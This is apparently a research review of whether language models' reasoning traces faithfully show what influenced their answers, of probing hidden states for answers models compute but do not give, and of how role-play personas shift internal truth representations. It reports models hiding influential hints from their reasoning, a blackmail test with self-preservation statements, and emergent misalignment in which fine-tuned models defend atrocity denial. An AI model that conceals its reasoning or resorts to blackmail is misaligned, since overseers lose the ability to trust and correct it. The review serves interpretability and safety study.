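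Lee, Kang and Shin (2026), in *Can We Entrust Justice to AI?*, added details about gender, race or relationships to murder mysteries written without them. Every model they tested sometimes called a detail irrelevant although it had already influenced the conclusion. Hostile relationships distorted the reasoning more than race or gender did, and the reasoning could be heavily affected even when the conclusion stayed correct. The details belonged to the scenario, so the results may not carry over to a role that the model itself plays. But they suggest that a sentence like "my background doesn't matter here" is weak evidence that the persona had no effect.

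### How often do traces leave out the cause?

A trace is faithful if it reflects what actually influenced the answer, and most measurements of faithfulness also use hints. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young extended the method to 12 open-weight models and 498 questions from MMLU and the graduate-level science set GPQA. Every hint pointed to a wrong option, for instance by attributing it to a Stanford professor. When a model switched to the hinted option, a judge checked whether the trace acknowledged the hint.

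The models' reasoning traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of 10,276 cases, ranging from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate was 79.4 per cent when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5 per cent when it was presented as the model's own earlier answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost twice its 2025 figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a more lenient definition of acknowledgement may explain the increase.

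The measured rate of faithfulness depends heavily on the definition used. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. Searching for set phrases gave a rate of 74.4 per cent, adding a panel of model judges raised it to 82.6 per cent, and a stricter judge that checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint gave 69.7 per cent. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, two of the methods differed by 30.6 points. A persona study that reports how often traces "mention the persona" would therefore need to explain what it counted as a mention.

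The trace still reveals much more than the visible reply. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched both the trace and the reply for words related to the hint. In 55.4 per cent of cases where the model had followed the hint, the words appeared only in the trace. They appeared in both places in 32.4 per cent, only in the reply in 0.5 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. The keywords include common words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", so some matches probably had nothing to do with the hint.

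These figures don't apply directly to personas. A hint points to one option, so researchers can check whether the model switched to it, but "a religious person" usually doesn't point to any particular wrong answer in chemistry. Even in tests with hints, some models would have changed their answer on a second attempt without the hint. In those cases the hint didn't cause the change, so leaving it out of the written reasoning isn't an omission. A persona study would need to run each question several times without the persona to estimate how many changes the persona caused.

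### Wrong steps that may not matter

Even a plainly visible wrong step may not have caused the wrong answer. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial word problems for which a program can check every line of the written working, or trace. They trained small models, about the size of GPT-2, only on valid traces. On problems as hard as those in training, right answers nearly always came with valid traces. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6 per cent of the right answers had invalid traces. More than half of these invalid traces passed the checks on form and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities, a mistake that a quick read could easily miss.

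In another version, the researchers trained a model on traces that belonged to different problems. It never produced a valid trace, but it still got 82 per cent of the ordinary problems right, mostly because it could answer the short ones without useful working. These are tiny models with unusual training, so the percentages are weak evidence about a current assistant. But the result shows why coders should also read the traces behind right answers. If wrong steps are almost as common in those traces as in the traces behind wrong answers, they can't explain much of the drop in scores.

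Larger models also write steps that have little effect. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) changed a model's internal activity at individual steps and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. It did for 76.9 per cent of steps in Qwen3-4B and 54.8 per cent in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. The usual test, which edits the text of a step and checks whether the answer changes, gave 88.2 per cent for Qwen3-4B on the same items, so it overstated how much the steps mattered.

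Where a step comes in the trace matters too. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that reasoning models often settle on an answer suddenly, well before they stop writing, and that the remaining steps don't change the answer's probability. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, also found that models settle early, especially on easy MMLU questions that mainly test recall. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-OSS-120B once the answer had settled cut the text by up to 80 per cent on MMLU and up to 30 per cent on harder GPQA questions, with similar accuracy. On easy recall questions, a model with a persona might settle on a wrong option early and write the faulty step afterwards to fit it.

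### Checks that go beyond reading

Moving part of a trace to another prompt can test what the trace contributes. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Branches* with DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B and 40 MMLU questions on which a hint, a professor's supposed opinion, made a wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they picked a trace in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They took the trace up to the end of each sentence, put that part in a prompt without the hint, and had the model finish it 100 times.

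The model gave the hinted answer more often as they moved more of the trace, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint had evidently biased many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30 per cent less often when the model had seen a hint.

The persona version would give the baseline model a partial trace written under a persona. If the baseline model finishes it with the same wrong answer, the text written so far is enough to produce the error. If it recovers, the persona was probably still having an effect after that point. But Ikram and colleagues show that a capable model may also recover by repairing a faulty trace. They removed the last line or two from flawed working on 587 maths problems and told models to continue without correcting any mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the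 intended wrong answer 21.6 per cent of the time and the correct one 70.4 per cent. For gpt-oss-20B with high reasoning effort, the figures were 49.9 and 17.9 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the wrong answer 40.4 per cent of the time with the standard prompt and 45.0 per cent with one that added a persona.

A better test would therefore have the model finish the same partial trace under both prompts. Cutting the invented trace just before "17 × 4 is 58" would show whether the persona makes that slip more likely, and cutting it just after would show whether the persona makes the model less likely to correct it. A further control would be to give the model none of the trace. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) passed partial traces from one model to another and found that, on MMLU-Pro, the receiving models did well even with none of the trace. A right answer from the baseline model may therefore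 not depend on the text it received.

If a partial trace begins "I was always hopeless at sums", the baseline model may continue playing the character, a problem that hidden hints mostly avoid. Removing such sentences would help, but editing the trace creates other problems. In a test about blackmail, Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences, or sentences copied from other traces, had no visible effect on the model's next steps about a quarter of the time, compared with 11.4 per cent for sentences the model had generated itself at that point.

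They also developed a way to test whether a model's stated reasons affect its decision. They removed a sentence and regenerated the rest of the trace, repeating this until the idea stopped coming back, then checked whether the decision changed. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after a few attempts and had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. The same method could test the statement "I never learned to multiply". If the model still chose (B) without that idea in its trace, the stated inability probably did not cause the choice.

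These published tests used hints, pupils' mistakes and blackmail scenarios. Even if they were repeated with personas, they would show only where an error enters the text and whether later steps depend on it. An error made as part of the role and a real one could give the same results, because the researcher would move either one along with the rest of the trace.

Outside researchers often can't run such tests on the leading commercial models. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) notes that providers typically hide the original traces and offer only answers, summaries or coarse controls over reasoning. A summary such as "calculated the product and got 398" would fit both the wrong step and the changed result in the table above, so researchers couldn't make the coding scheme's most useful distinction.

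## How can one tell that a model has computed an answer it does not give?

A model that writes 398 for 17 × 24 may still have computed the correct answer, 408. Even if its reasoning trace never mentions 408, researchers who can run the model themselves can look for it in the hidden states. They usually use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true, from the numbers in a hidden state. Probes often identify the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. Showing that the model had computed that answer is harder, because a probe can also succeed by using clues in the question or in the wording of the answer.

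### Building a linear probe

A probe needs a set of cases with known labels. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested whether small models can tell if a conclusion follows from a list of premises. They took 600 short arguments, covering 30 logical structures in 20 topics each, and paired each argument with a valid conclusion and an invalid one, for a total of 1,200 cases. The invalid conclusion differed from the valid one by a single edit, which usually made a positive statement negative or the reverse.

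They then ran the model on every case and recorded its hidden state at one layer and one position, such as the last token of the prompt. To these they fitted a logistic regression, which gives each number in the hidden state a weight:

probability that the conclusion is valid = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. The product *w* · *h* is the sum of each number in *h* multiplied by its weight. Training changes *w* and *b* but not the language model.

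The last step is to test the probe on cases it hasn't seen. Villuri and colleagues trained it on 29 logical structures, tested it on the thirtieth, and repeated this with each structure held out in turn. Holding back random cases would have been too easy a test, because the training data would have included every structure, just with other topics. They also chose the layer using only the training structures, since trying every layer on the test cases and reporting the best one would have made the probe look better than it was.

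The claim determines how different the test cases need to be. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models Know More Than They Show* that probes for truthfulness generalise only between tasks that need similar skills. A probe that works on trivia may therefore fail on arithmetic.

### Information the model has but may not use

A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains decodable information, but not that the model uses it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny two-layer models to complete strings of nested brackets, such as ([{}]). To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The researchers could decode how deeply nested each position was, but removing that information from the hidden states didn't lower accuracy on the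 harder versions of the task. When they instead stopped the model from attending to the matching bracket, accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 97 percentage points. Blocking a random link lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. However, further tests suggested that the nesting information played some part in directing the model's attention.

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information in its hidden state by changing that state and seeing whether the answer changes. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied medical questions that a model could answer correctly on repeated attempts but got wrong after long reasoning. A probe detected these failures with a balanced accuracy of 71.6 per cent, but none of 29 ways of pushing the hidden state in a fixed direction corrected them.

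If pushing a model's activations in some direction doesn't change its behaviour, that doesn't prove the model ignores the information, because the direction may have been wrong. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), the features that a true-or-false probe weights most heavily aren't necessarily the ones that drive the model's behaviour. Intervening on features chosen partly for their activity level changed the behaviour nearly three times as often as intervening on those closest to the probe's direction.

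A claim of hidden knowledge requires evidence that the model computed the answer. The model need not have used that answer, since the claim is about answers that it computes and then fails to give.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge in a way that researchers can measure. For one question, they collect right answers and plausible wrong ones, score them all, and calculate

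*K* = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

The result depends on the scoring method. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer or of replying "True" when asked whether it is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the hidden state after the model has processed the question and answer. By the paper's definition, a model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a clearly higher average *K* than any external one.

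One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. They paired each of two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs. For Gemma-2-9B, the probability of generating the answer was higher for the right answer in 3 of the 8 pairs, the probability of "True" was higher in 5, and the probe's score was higher in all 8.

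The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. The probe beat every external score for all three models and all four types of question. The average relative gap was 40 per cent, equivalent to a *K* of 0.70 against one of 0.50. The gap was 14 per cent for Llama-3-8B, 48 per cent for Mistral-7B and 57 per cent for Gemma. In a smaller test, Qwen3-32B had a gap of 12.5 per cent.

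Most surprisingly, in 9 per cent of questions the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Under stricter conditions, which also required the model to assign the right answer a probability below 1 per cent, the figure was 7.2 per cent.

The researchers had to add those answers to the list themselves, so the result is about recognition, just as someone who can't recall a name may still pick it out when they see it. Similarly, a probe might score 408 above 398 as the answer to 17 × 24 once the model has processed both numbers. That wouldn't show that the model had worked out 408 when it wrote 398.

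Gekhman and colleagues kept every person, company and other item in the training questions out of the test questions, so that the probe couldn't simply learn the facts. The comparison between the probe and the external scores is still slightly uneven, because only the probe was trained on labelled examples.

### A model that always says YES

Villuri and colleagues looked for the point where a model loses the answer. Their smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered YES to all 1,200 logic cases, so its accuracy was exactly 50 per cent. It still answered YES every time when they reordered the options. Yet a probe on its hidden states reached an AUC of 0.964, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

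Part of that came from how plausible the conclusions were. With the premises removed, a probe still reached 0.817, since some of the false conclusions sound odd whatever the premises are. But when the false conclusion used the same words as the true one with the roles of two things swapped, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. So the model had apparently done some of the reasoning.

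The researchers then looked at the answer margin, which is the model's score for YES minus its score for NO. For a one-word answer, it is

*m* = *u* · *h*ₗ

where *h*ₗ is the final hidden state and *u* is the difference between the two lists of weights that the model uses to score YES and NO. A model that has to choose between the two words says YES when *m* is above zero. No probe or training is necessary to calculate it.

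The margin had an AUC of 0.887, so most of the information had reached the model's output scores. But the margins averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero and all 1,200 were positive, so the model always answered YES. For example, if a valid conclusion had a margin of 3.5 and a false one had 2.4, the model would rank them correctly but answer YES to both.

Moving the threshold from zero to about 2.93 raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. Villuri and colleagues fitted the threshold on 29 structures and tested it on the thirtieth, as they had with the probe. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well and required no labelled cases, though it relied on knowing that half of the conclusions were valid.

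Adding four worked examples to the prompt had much the same effect. The average margin moved almost exactly to zero, accuracy rose to 81.4 per cent, and the order of the cases stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.79. Letting the model reason in writing raised accuracy further, to 90.2 per cent, probably because writing let it do more of the computation.

The table compares three sizes of Qwen3 on the same cases.

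| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy under forced choice | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUC of the answer margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a corrected threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8B model scored lower than the 4B model on written answers because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. In the two larger models, the probe's lead over the margin shrank to about 0.01.

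The threshold also explains much of the effect of wording on accuracy. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and option order, accuracy was lower the further the average margin was from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. A persona prompt might also shift the threshold, for instance by making a model more agreeable.

A threshold can't explain every low score. When arbitrary letters stood for "supported" and "not supported", the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 in one option order, so it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. The model had only mixed up what the letters meant, but in a forced-choice test this would look like deliberate avoidance of the right answer.

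### Miscalibration, concealment and absence

When a model's answers contain no information, as with 1,200 YESes, Villuri and colleagues distinguish three situations by comparing the margin with the probe.

| Situation | Answer margin | Probe | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | High AUC | High AUC | Moving the threshold |
| Concealment | AUC near 0.5 | High AUC | Only access to the hidden states |
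| Absence | Low AUC | About as low | Nothing |

Qwen3-0.6B's logic answers mostly showed miscalibration, with a little concealment, since the probe did 0.076 better than the margin. "Absence" here means that no linear probe found anything more, so the model could still hold the answer in a form that such a probe can't decode.

The researchers built a spatial task to check that their method could give a negative result. An ant starts at the centre of a grid and makes several moves, such as three units left and two up, and the model has to say whether it ends at a given position. Each false position was the true endpoint of another path, so the position alone gave no clue to the answer, and a probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500.

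Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, so there was almost no sign that the model had computed the answer. On paths of two or three moves, the margin's AUC was 0.587 and the probe's was 0.704. The model had evidently computed part of the answer, and more of that part was missing from the margin than in the logic task.

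Many studies compare the probe only with the answer the model gives, so they can't distinguish miscalibration from concealment. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer found the right value in 73.9 per cent of the trials where the model had output a wrong one. The paper interprets this to mean that the information is present but not used.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) shows why it may be too quick to conclude from a probe's success that a model has computed an answer it does not give. Suppose the right answer is 0 or 1, equally often, and the model gives whichever answer it scores higher. Its score for 0 is always 0. Its score for 1 is −2 when the right answer is 0 and −1 when the right answer is 1. The model therefore always says 0 and is wrong half the time. A probe could find the right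 answer on every one of those errors, but so could anyone who looked at the model's score for 1.

A fairer comparison is between a classifier trained on the hidden state and one trained on the model's scores for all the possible answers. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this with the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, which had to remember which item went with which name. On the 193 questions the model got wrong, they detected no advantage for the hidden state, but with only 20 training examples per answer, they could have missed a modest one.

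### Clues in the question and the answer

In the logic task, the model could only reply YES or NO, so the form of its answer did not show whether it was correct. But when Villuri and colleagues had models write the conclusions themselves, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it looked complete, predicted correctness about as well as hidden-state probes or better. With strict marking, the 4B model's text features reached an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for its hidden states. The models often failed by writing fragments, which can be recognized from the text alone.

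A further problem was that keyword marking depends partly on how an answer is worded, so a probe that detects wording can appear to detect correctness. Under strict marking, the share of correct answers fell from 15.7 to 5.5 per cent, and the text features, which had roughly matched the probes, clearly outperformed them.

How much hidden states seem to add also depends on what they are compared with. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.80 to 0.97 for internal probes and 0.44 to 0.64 for methods based on outputs, and concludes that models don't express the signal in their outputs. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, used a stronger baseline that combined the text of the answer, its length and format, the prompt, the output probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. Adding hidden states to this baseline raised Llama-3.1-8B's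 AUC by 0.039 on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, but added only about 0.004 on open questions that asked for the catalogue number of a security weakness or attack technique. The open questions left little room for improvement, since for one model the catalogue number alone gave an AUC of 0.983.

A probe may also just learn which questions are hard. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question controls for difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) made this comparison in models that pass their hidden states through the same layers several times. In 74 per cent of 73 pairs, a probe gave the higher score to the attempt that would turn out right, before the model had stated an answer. Predictions based on output probabilities and features of the question were correct in 52 per cent. This is better evidence than most that hidden states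 contain information about more than difficulty, but the sample is small, and the 95 per cent interval for the probe runs from 64 to 83 per cent.

### Other models' hidden states

If a probe detects information that only the model being tested has, its predictions should be worse when it uses another model's hidden states. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues tested this in *Masked by Consensus* (2026) with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Probes used one model's hidden states after it had processed a question to predict whether that model, or one of the other two, would answer correctly. On the full test sets, another model's hidden states usually worked about as well as the model's own.

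One reason is that models tend to get the same questions right and the same ones wrong, as they did for about 80 per cent of the factual questions and 75 per cent of the mathematical ones. The researchers therefore looked separately at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own hidden states had a consistent but small advantage on the factual questions in this group, closing about 5 per cent of the remaining gap to a perfect AUC, and no advantage on the mathematical ones.

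This objection is strong against probes that predict whether a model will be right, because much of what they detect is probably the question's difficulty. It is weaker against Gekhman and colleagues, who ranked different answers to the same question. A tie between two models' hidden states also doesn't show that the first model lacks the answer, since both may have it.

A probe may also detect recall rather than truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) found that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned. When errors came from false associations in the training data, the hidden states looked much like those for correct answers. A model that had learned to link Australia's capital with Sydney might therefore look as if it were recalling a fact when it answered "Sydney".

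### A single direction for correctness

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Correctness Is a Direction* that models' hidden states contain more information about correctness than the models use when answering. They averaged the difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers to 50 questions, which gave a direction. They then chose answers to new questions by how far each answer's hidden state lay in that direction. Across five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this was up to 32 percentage points more accurate than using the models' output probabilities on science and general-knowledge questions. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the gain was 38 to 52 points.

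The size of the lead depends on the baseline, which scored each answer's text separately by its average probability per token. A right answer could therefore score low just because its wording was unusual. The model might do better if it received all the options together and replied with a letter, so some of the apparent hidden knowledge may have been available from the outputs.

The large lead on TruthfulQA also needed a direction based on questions from that test. In the three smallest models, a direction based on science questions gained only 5 to 13 points there. The method may partly have picked up how true answers in TruthfulQA tend to be worded. The science direction did not improve free-text answers. When it was used to choose among five answers a model had written to each trivia question, accuracy was 35.3 per cent, compared with 36.0 for the model's ordinary answer.

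### Refusals and invented answers

A refusal could also hide a right answer. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked three small models 784 factual questions, many about events after the models' training data ended. Qwen3-1.7B refused to answer 147 and got 402 wrong.

A probe on Qwen's hidden state just before the first word of the reply could separate upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers with an AUC of 0.944. Its accuracy was 7.4 points higher than that of the best classifier without access to the hidden states, and for Gemma 2 2B the lead was 16.3 points. The hidden state was much less useful for predicting whether Qwen's answer would be right, adding at most 3 points, which is within the noise.

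Kazei then pushed the hidden state away from refusal on 30 questions that Qwen had refused. With the strongest push, 23 refusals became wrong answers and 5 stayed refusals, which leaves at most 2 right answers. Qwen seems to have computed very few right answers that it didn't give. But all of its refusals concerned events after its training data ended, so it probably couldn't have answered correctly. The result could differ for questions that a model answers correctly at baseline and refuses only under a persona.

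Pushing Qwen's hidden state towards refusal on 30 questions it had answered wrongly made nearly all its replies start with a typical refusal opening, such as "As". Only about 30 per cent of the replies ended as refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Writing the opening for the model, without changing its hidden state, had the same effect. The direction that Kazei found therefore seems to control how the reply starts, and the model's knowledge of the fact affects what comes next.

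### Minimum controls for a claim of hidden knowledge

The table lists other ways in which a probe could succeed, with a control for each.

| Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The probe learned patterns that recur in the test | Hold out whole kinds of question, and choose the layer without using test results |
| The marking rewards certain wording | Use exact labels or check the marking by hand |
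| The probe detects difficult questions | Compare right and wrong answers to the same question |
| The answer's wording gives it away | Train a classifier on the answer text alone |
| Other models reveal just as much | Use another model's hidden states, and test where the two models disagree |
| The output scores already contain the answer | Compare the probe with the answer margin and with a classifier trained on all the answer scores |

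The probe's lead over the best of these alternatives on the same questions then measures the hidden knowledge. For Qwen3-8B on the logic task, the lead over the margin was 0.008 in AUC, with a 95 per cent interval from about zero to 0.019. Kazei warns that picking the best of 29 layers gives a probe a slight advantage even when there is no signal, so a lead of a point or two in accuracy isn't good evidence of hidden knowledge.

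The method should also find nothing when the information is absent, as with the ant's longer paths, where it found almost nothing. To claim that the model uses the information, researchers need to change it and compare the effect with that of an equally large change in a random direction.

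## Does a model playing a role still represent the right answer?

A model playing Aristotle may claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. Its hidden states might still represent the claim as false, in which case the role has changed only what the model writes. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested this with characters from the past, whose beliefs are fairly well known.

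### Darwin's false beliefs

Their main comparison uses two kinds of falsehood. Era-believed falsehoods are claims the character would probably have accepted. For Darwin in 1882, one example is that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. Era-false statements are also false and cover similar topics, but the character would have rejected them. If a model playing Darwin adopts his worldview, its hidden states should start to mark the era-believed falsehoods as true, but not the era-false statements.

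Ten of the 15 personas are real people, including Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five are types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 statements of each kind for each persona. The two main models were Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a linear probe on 800 true and 800 false statements without a persona, then used it to score the hidden state at the end of each era statement.

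They induced the personas in four ways. A persona prompt described the character's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge. In-context examples gave up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life without naming the character. Ordinary fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers in the character's voice. In Open Character Training, another model wrote replies based on a short description of the character's voice and worldview. The model being trained learned to prefer those replies to its own, then trained on self-descriptions in character.

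Llama adopted the characters well in most cases. Asked about its name, birthplace and era, it answered in character 100 per cent of the time with a persona prompt and 98.4 per cent after fine-tuning, but only 50.4 per cent with 32 in-context examples. A small internal change with in-context examples may therefore be partly because the model hadn't taken on the role.

For comparison, the researchers included emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. After training on bad medical advice, Llama gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions 6 per cent of the time, up from 0 per cent.

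### How far the truth scores moved

To compare models, Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled the probe's scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. The table shows the results for Llama. The last two columns come from conversations in which the model had already stated a false claim.

| Training | Statements scored | Shift towards "true" | Stood by the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim later |
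|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persona fine-tuning | Era-believed falsehoods | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | Era-believed falsehoods | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | Denial of atrocities, praise for their perpetrators | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, false statements that people of the era believed averaged 0.43, so their average before it must have been about 0.38. True statements that the characters would have accepted averaged 0.86. On Qwen, the three shifts were +0.04, +0.089 and +0.15.

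The ranking of the three methods is more reliable than the differences between their figures. The misaligned model's +0.28 is for claims about atrocities, so it measures something different from the other two figures. The +0.124 comes from layer 30 of Llama, and elsewhere the paper presents it as a gap between era-believed and era-false statements. Layer 30 is also a poor place to measure, because when the researchers checked their original probe on statements in chat format, it ranked true above false no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. It reached an AUC of 0.92 at layer 56. At that layer, the gap after Open Character Training was +0.201 with a retrained probe but +0.04 with the original one.

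The shift also depends on the amount of training. In a separate test, training Llama to play Ada Lovelace produced a shift of −0.03 after 4,000 examples and +0.17 after 7,049. Emergent misalignment still produced larger shifts with the same number of examples, at +0.18 and +0.44.

### Are you sure?

In the challenge test, the researchers wrote the model's first reply, in which the character stated a false claim that people of his or her era believed. The user then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A judge model recorded whether the character stood by the claim. In the generalization test, the researchers asked a new question whose answer depended on the claim. For example, if Darwin had said that light needs the aether, they might ask whether light could cross a space that contained no aether.

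The model with ordinary fine-tuning defended 14.2 per cent of era-believed falsehoods, 0.5 per cent of era-false statements and 64.9 per cent of truths from the character's era. Backing down can be in character, since the instructions for Darwin describe him as modest and say he "will acknowledge uncertainty". But modesty alone wouldn't make the model more than four times as likely to defend the truths as the era-believed falsehoods. The model also often withdrew the false claim while still speaking as the character, so it hadn't simply dropped the role.

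The emergent misalignment results are harder to interpret. The 56 and 82 per cent figures cover 13 categories of statement, including ordinary factual errors such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany". The misaligned models defended these errors at high rates too, although on Llama the errors' truth scores had moved by only 0.01. A model can therefore defend a claim because it tends to stand by its answers, not because it represents the claim as true. For the fine-tuned personas, the probe and the challenge test agreed a little better. The model defended about 7 per cent of statements whose probe score was one standard deviation below average, and 27 per cent of those one standard deviation above.

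*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also finds that playing a bad character differs from emergent misalignment. Ordinary models told to play a toxic persona scored low on care and fairness, while models made misaligned by training on insecure code still scored high on both.

### A gap of 0.86 without a rise

The paper also reports a much larger number, which seems to contradict the claim that role-play changes little inside the model:

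protection gap = change in score for era-believed falsehoods − change in score for era-false statements

With a persona prompt, Llama's protection gap was +0.86 at layer 56, and it was positive for all 15 personas. On a scale where 0 is false and 1 is true, a gap of that size would move Darwin's errors most of the way to "true".

But the gap arose because the scores of era-believed falsehoods fell less than those of era-false statements. At layer 30, where the paper breaks the changes down by category, the persona prompt lowered the scores of era-believed falsehoods by 0.91 and of era-false statements by 1.88, a gap of 0.97. The scores of simple facts that are true in any era fell by 2.38. Since the scores of both truths and falsehoods fell, much of the change is probably a side effect of putting a long prompt before the statement.

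The +0.86 is also in the probe's raw scores, which don't run from 0 to 1. The scale makes a large difference for Qwen, whose gap with 32 in-context examples was +1.18 in raw scores but +0.033 after rescaling, at the same layer. With a persona prompt, Qwen's rescaled gap was also +0.033, and was positive for only 9 of the 15 personas.

On Llama, some of the gap has little to do with the particular character. When the researchers gave it biographical facts from the other personas, the gap at layer 30 was still +0.67, compared with +0.88 for the right persona's facts. On Qwen, only the right persona's facts produced a positive gap. So a persona prompt seems to make a model represent the character's errors as slightly less false than other errors, but the model still doesn't represent them as true.

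### From false beliefs to wrong answers

These results are evidence against the idea that a persona lowers scores by erasing facts from the model. If a model with a persona misses a simple recall question that it gets right at baseline, it probably still stores the fact.

Extending this result to questions that take work is a much bigger step. A belief in the aether supplies a particular wrong answer, whereas being bad at chemistry doesn't, and none of the 15 personas was built around low ability. The model also only had to read single statements of under 30 words. A model that slips on 17 × 4 while working out 17 × 24 may never compute 408, in which case its hidden states don't contain the right answer. We can't learn from a study of false beliefs how often that happens.

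Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe could also track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether it is true, and era-believed falsehoods sound plausible almost by definition. However, without a persona, era-believed falsehoods scored about the same as era-false statements. If the probe simply measured how believable a claim once was, the era-believed falsehoods should have scored higher.

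A different probe distinguished the two kinds of falsehood with 95.2 per cent accuracy, using a direction almost unrelated to the truth direction. The model can therefore represent what people of an era believed separately from what is true, which would help it play Darwin while still representing modern science.

Behavioural evidence also suggests that a role leaves knowledge in place. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, the open-weight models that leaked hidden facts revealed too much rather than forgetting, and most of them could correctly state what their character was unable to understand.

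### When the probe itself flips

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found much larger changes during role-play. They gave Gemma-3-27B yes-or-no questions, added each possible answer in turn, and read the hidden state at the word "Yes" or "No".

In their simplest test, they told the model that it was opposite day and that it should give the opposite of the real answer. Its accuracy on general science questions fell from 99.0 to 11.8 per cent, and a probe trained on ordinary prompts began scoring wrong answers as more factual than right ones. The model must still have had the right answers, because it couldn't otherwise have reversed nearly nine in ten of them. The probe had apparently learned which answer the model was supposed to give.

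They then trained a probe that also worked on opposite day and replayed scripted conversations to the model. In one, the model's character starts by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. On questions about chakras, accuracy fell from 77.8 per cent to zero and the new probe's scores flipped too. On general science questions, accuracy stayed at 95 per cent and the probe's scores kept roughly their original order. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the scores switched back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun had almost no such effect, presumably because it was plainly fiction and gave the model no role to continue.

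I'm inclined to see less conflict with the Darwin results than the two titles suggest.

The flips affected claims central to the role, after the model had defended them in character for several turns. A chemistry question that follows a one-line persona is more like the general science questions, which did not flip.

Larger models also changed more. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4B version, so results from small models may understate it.

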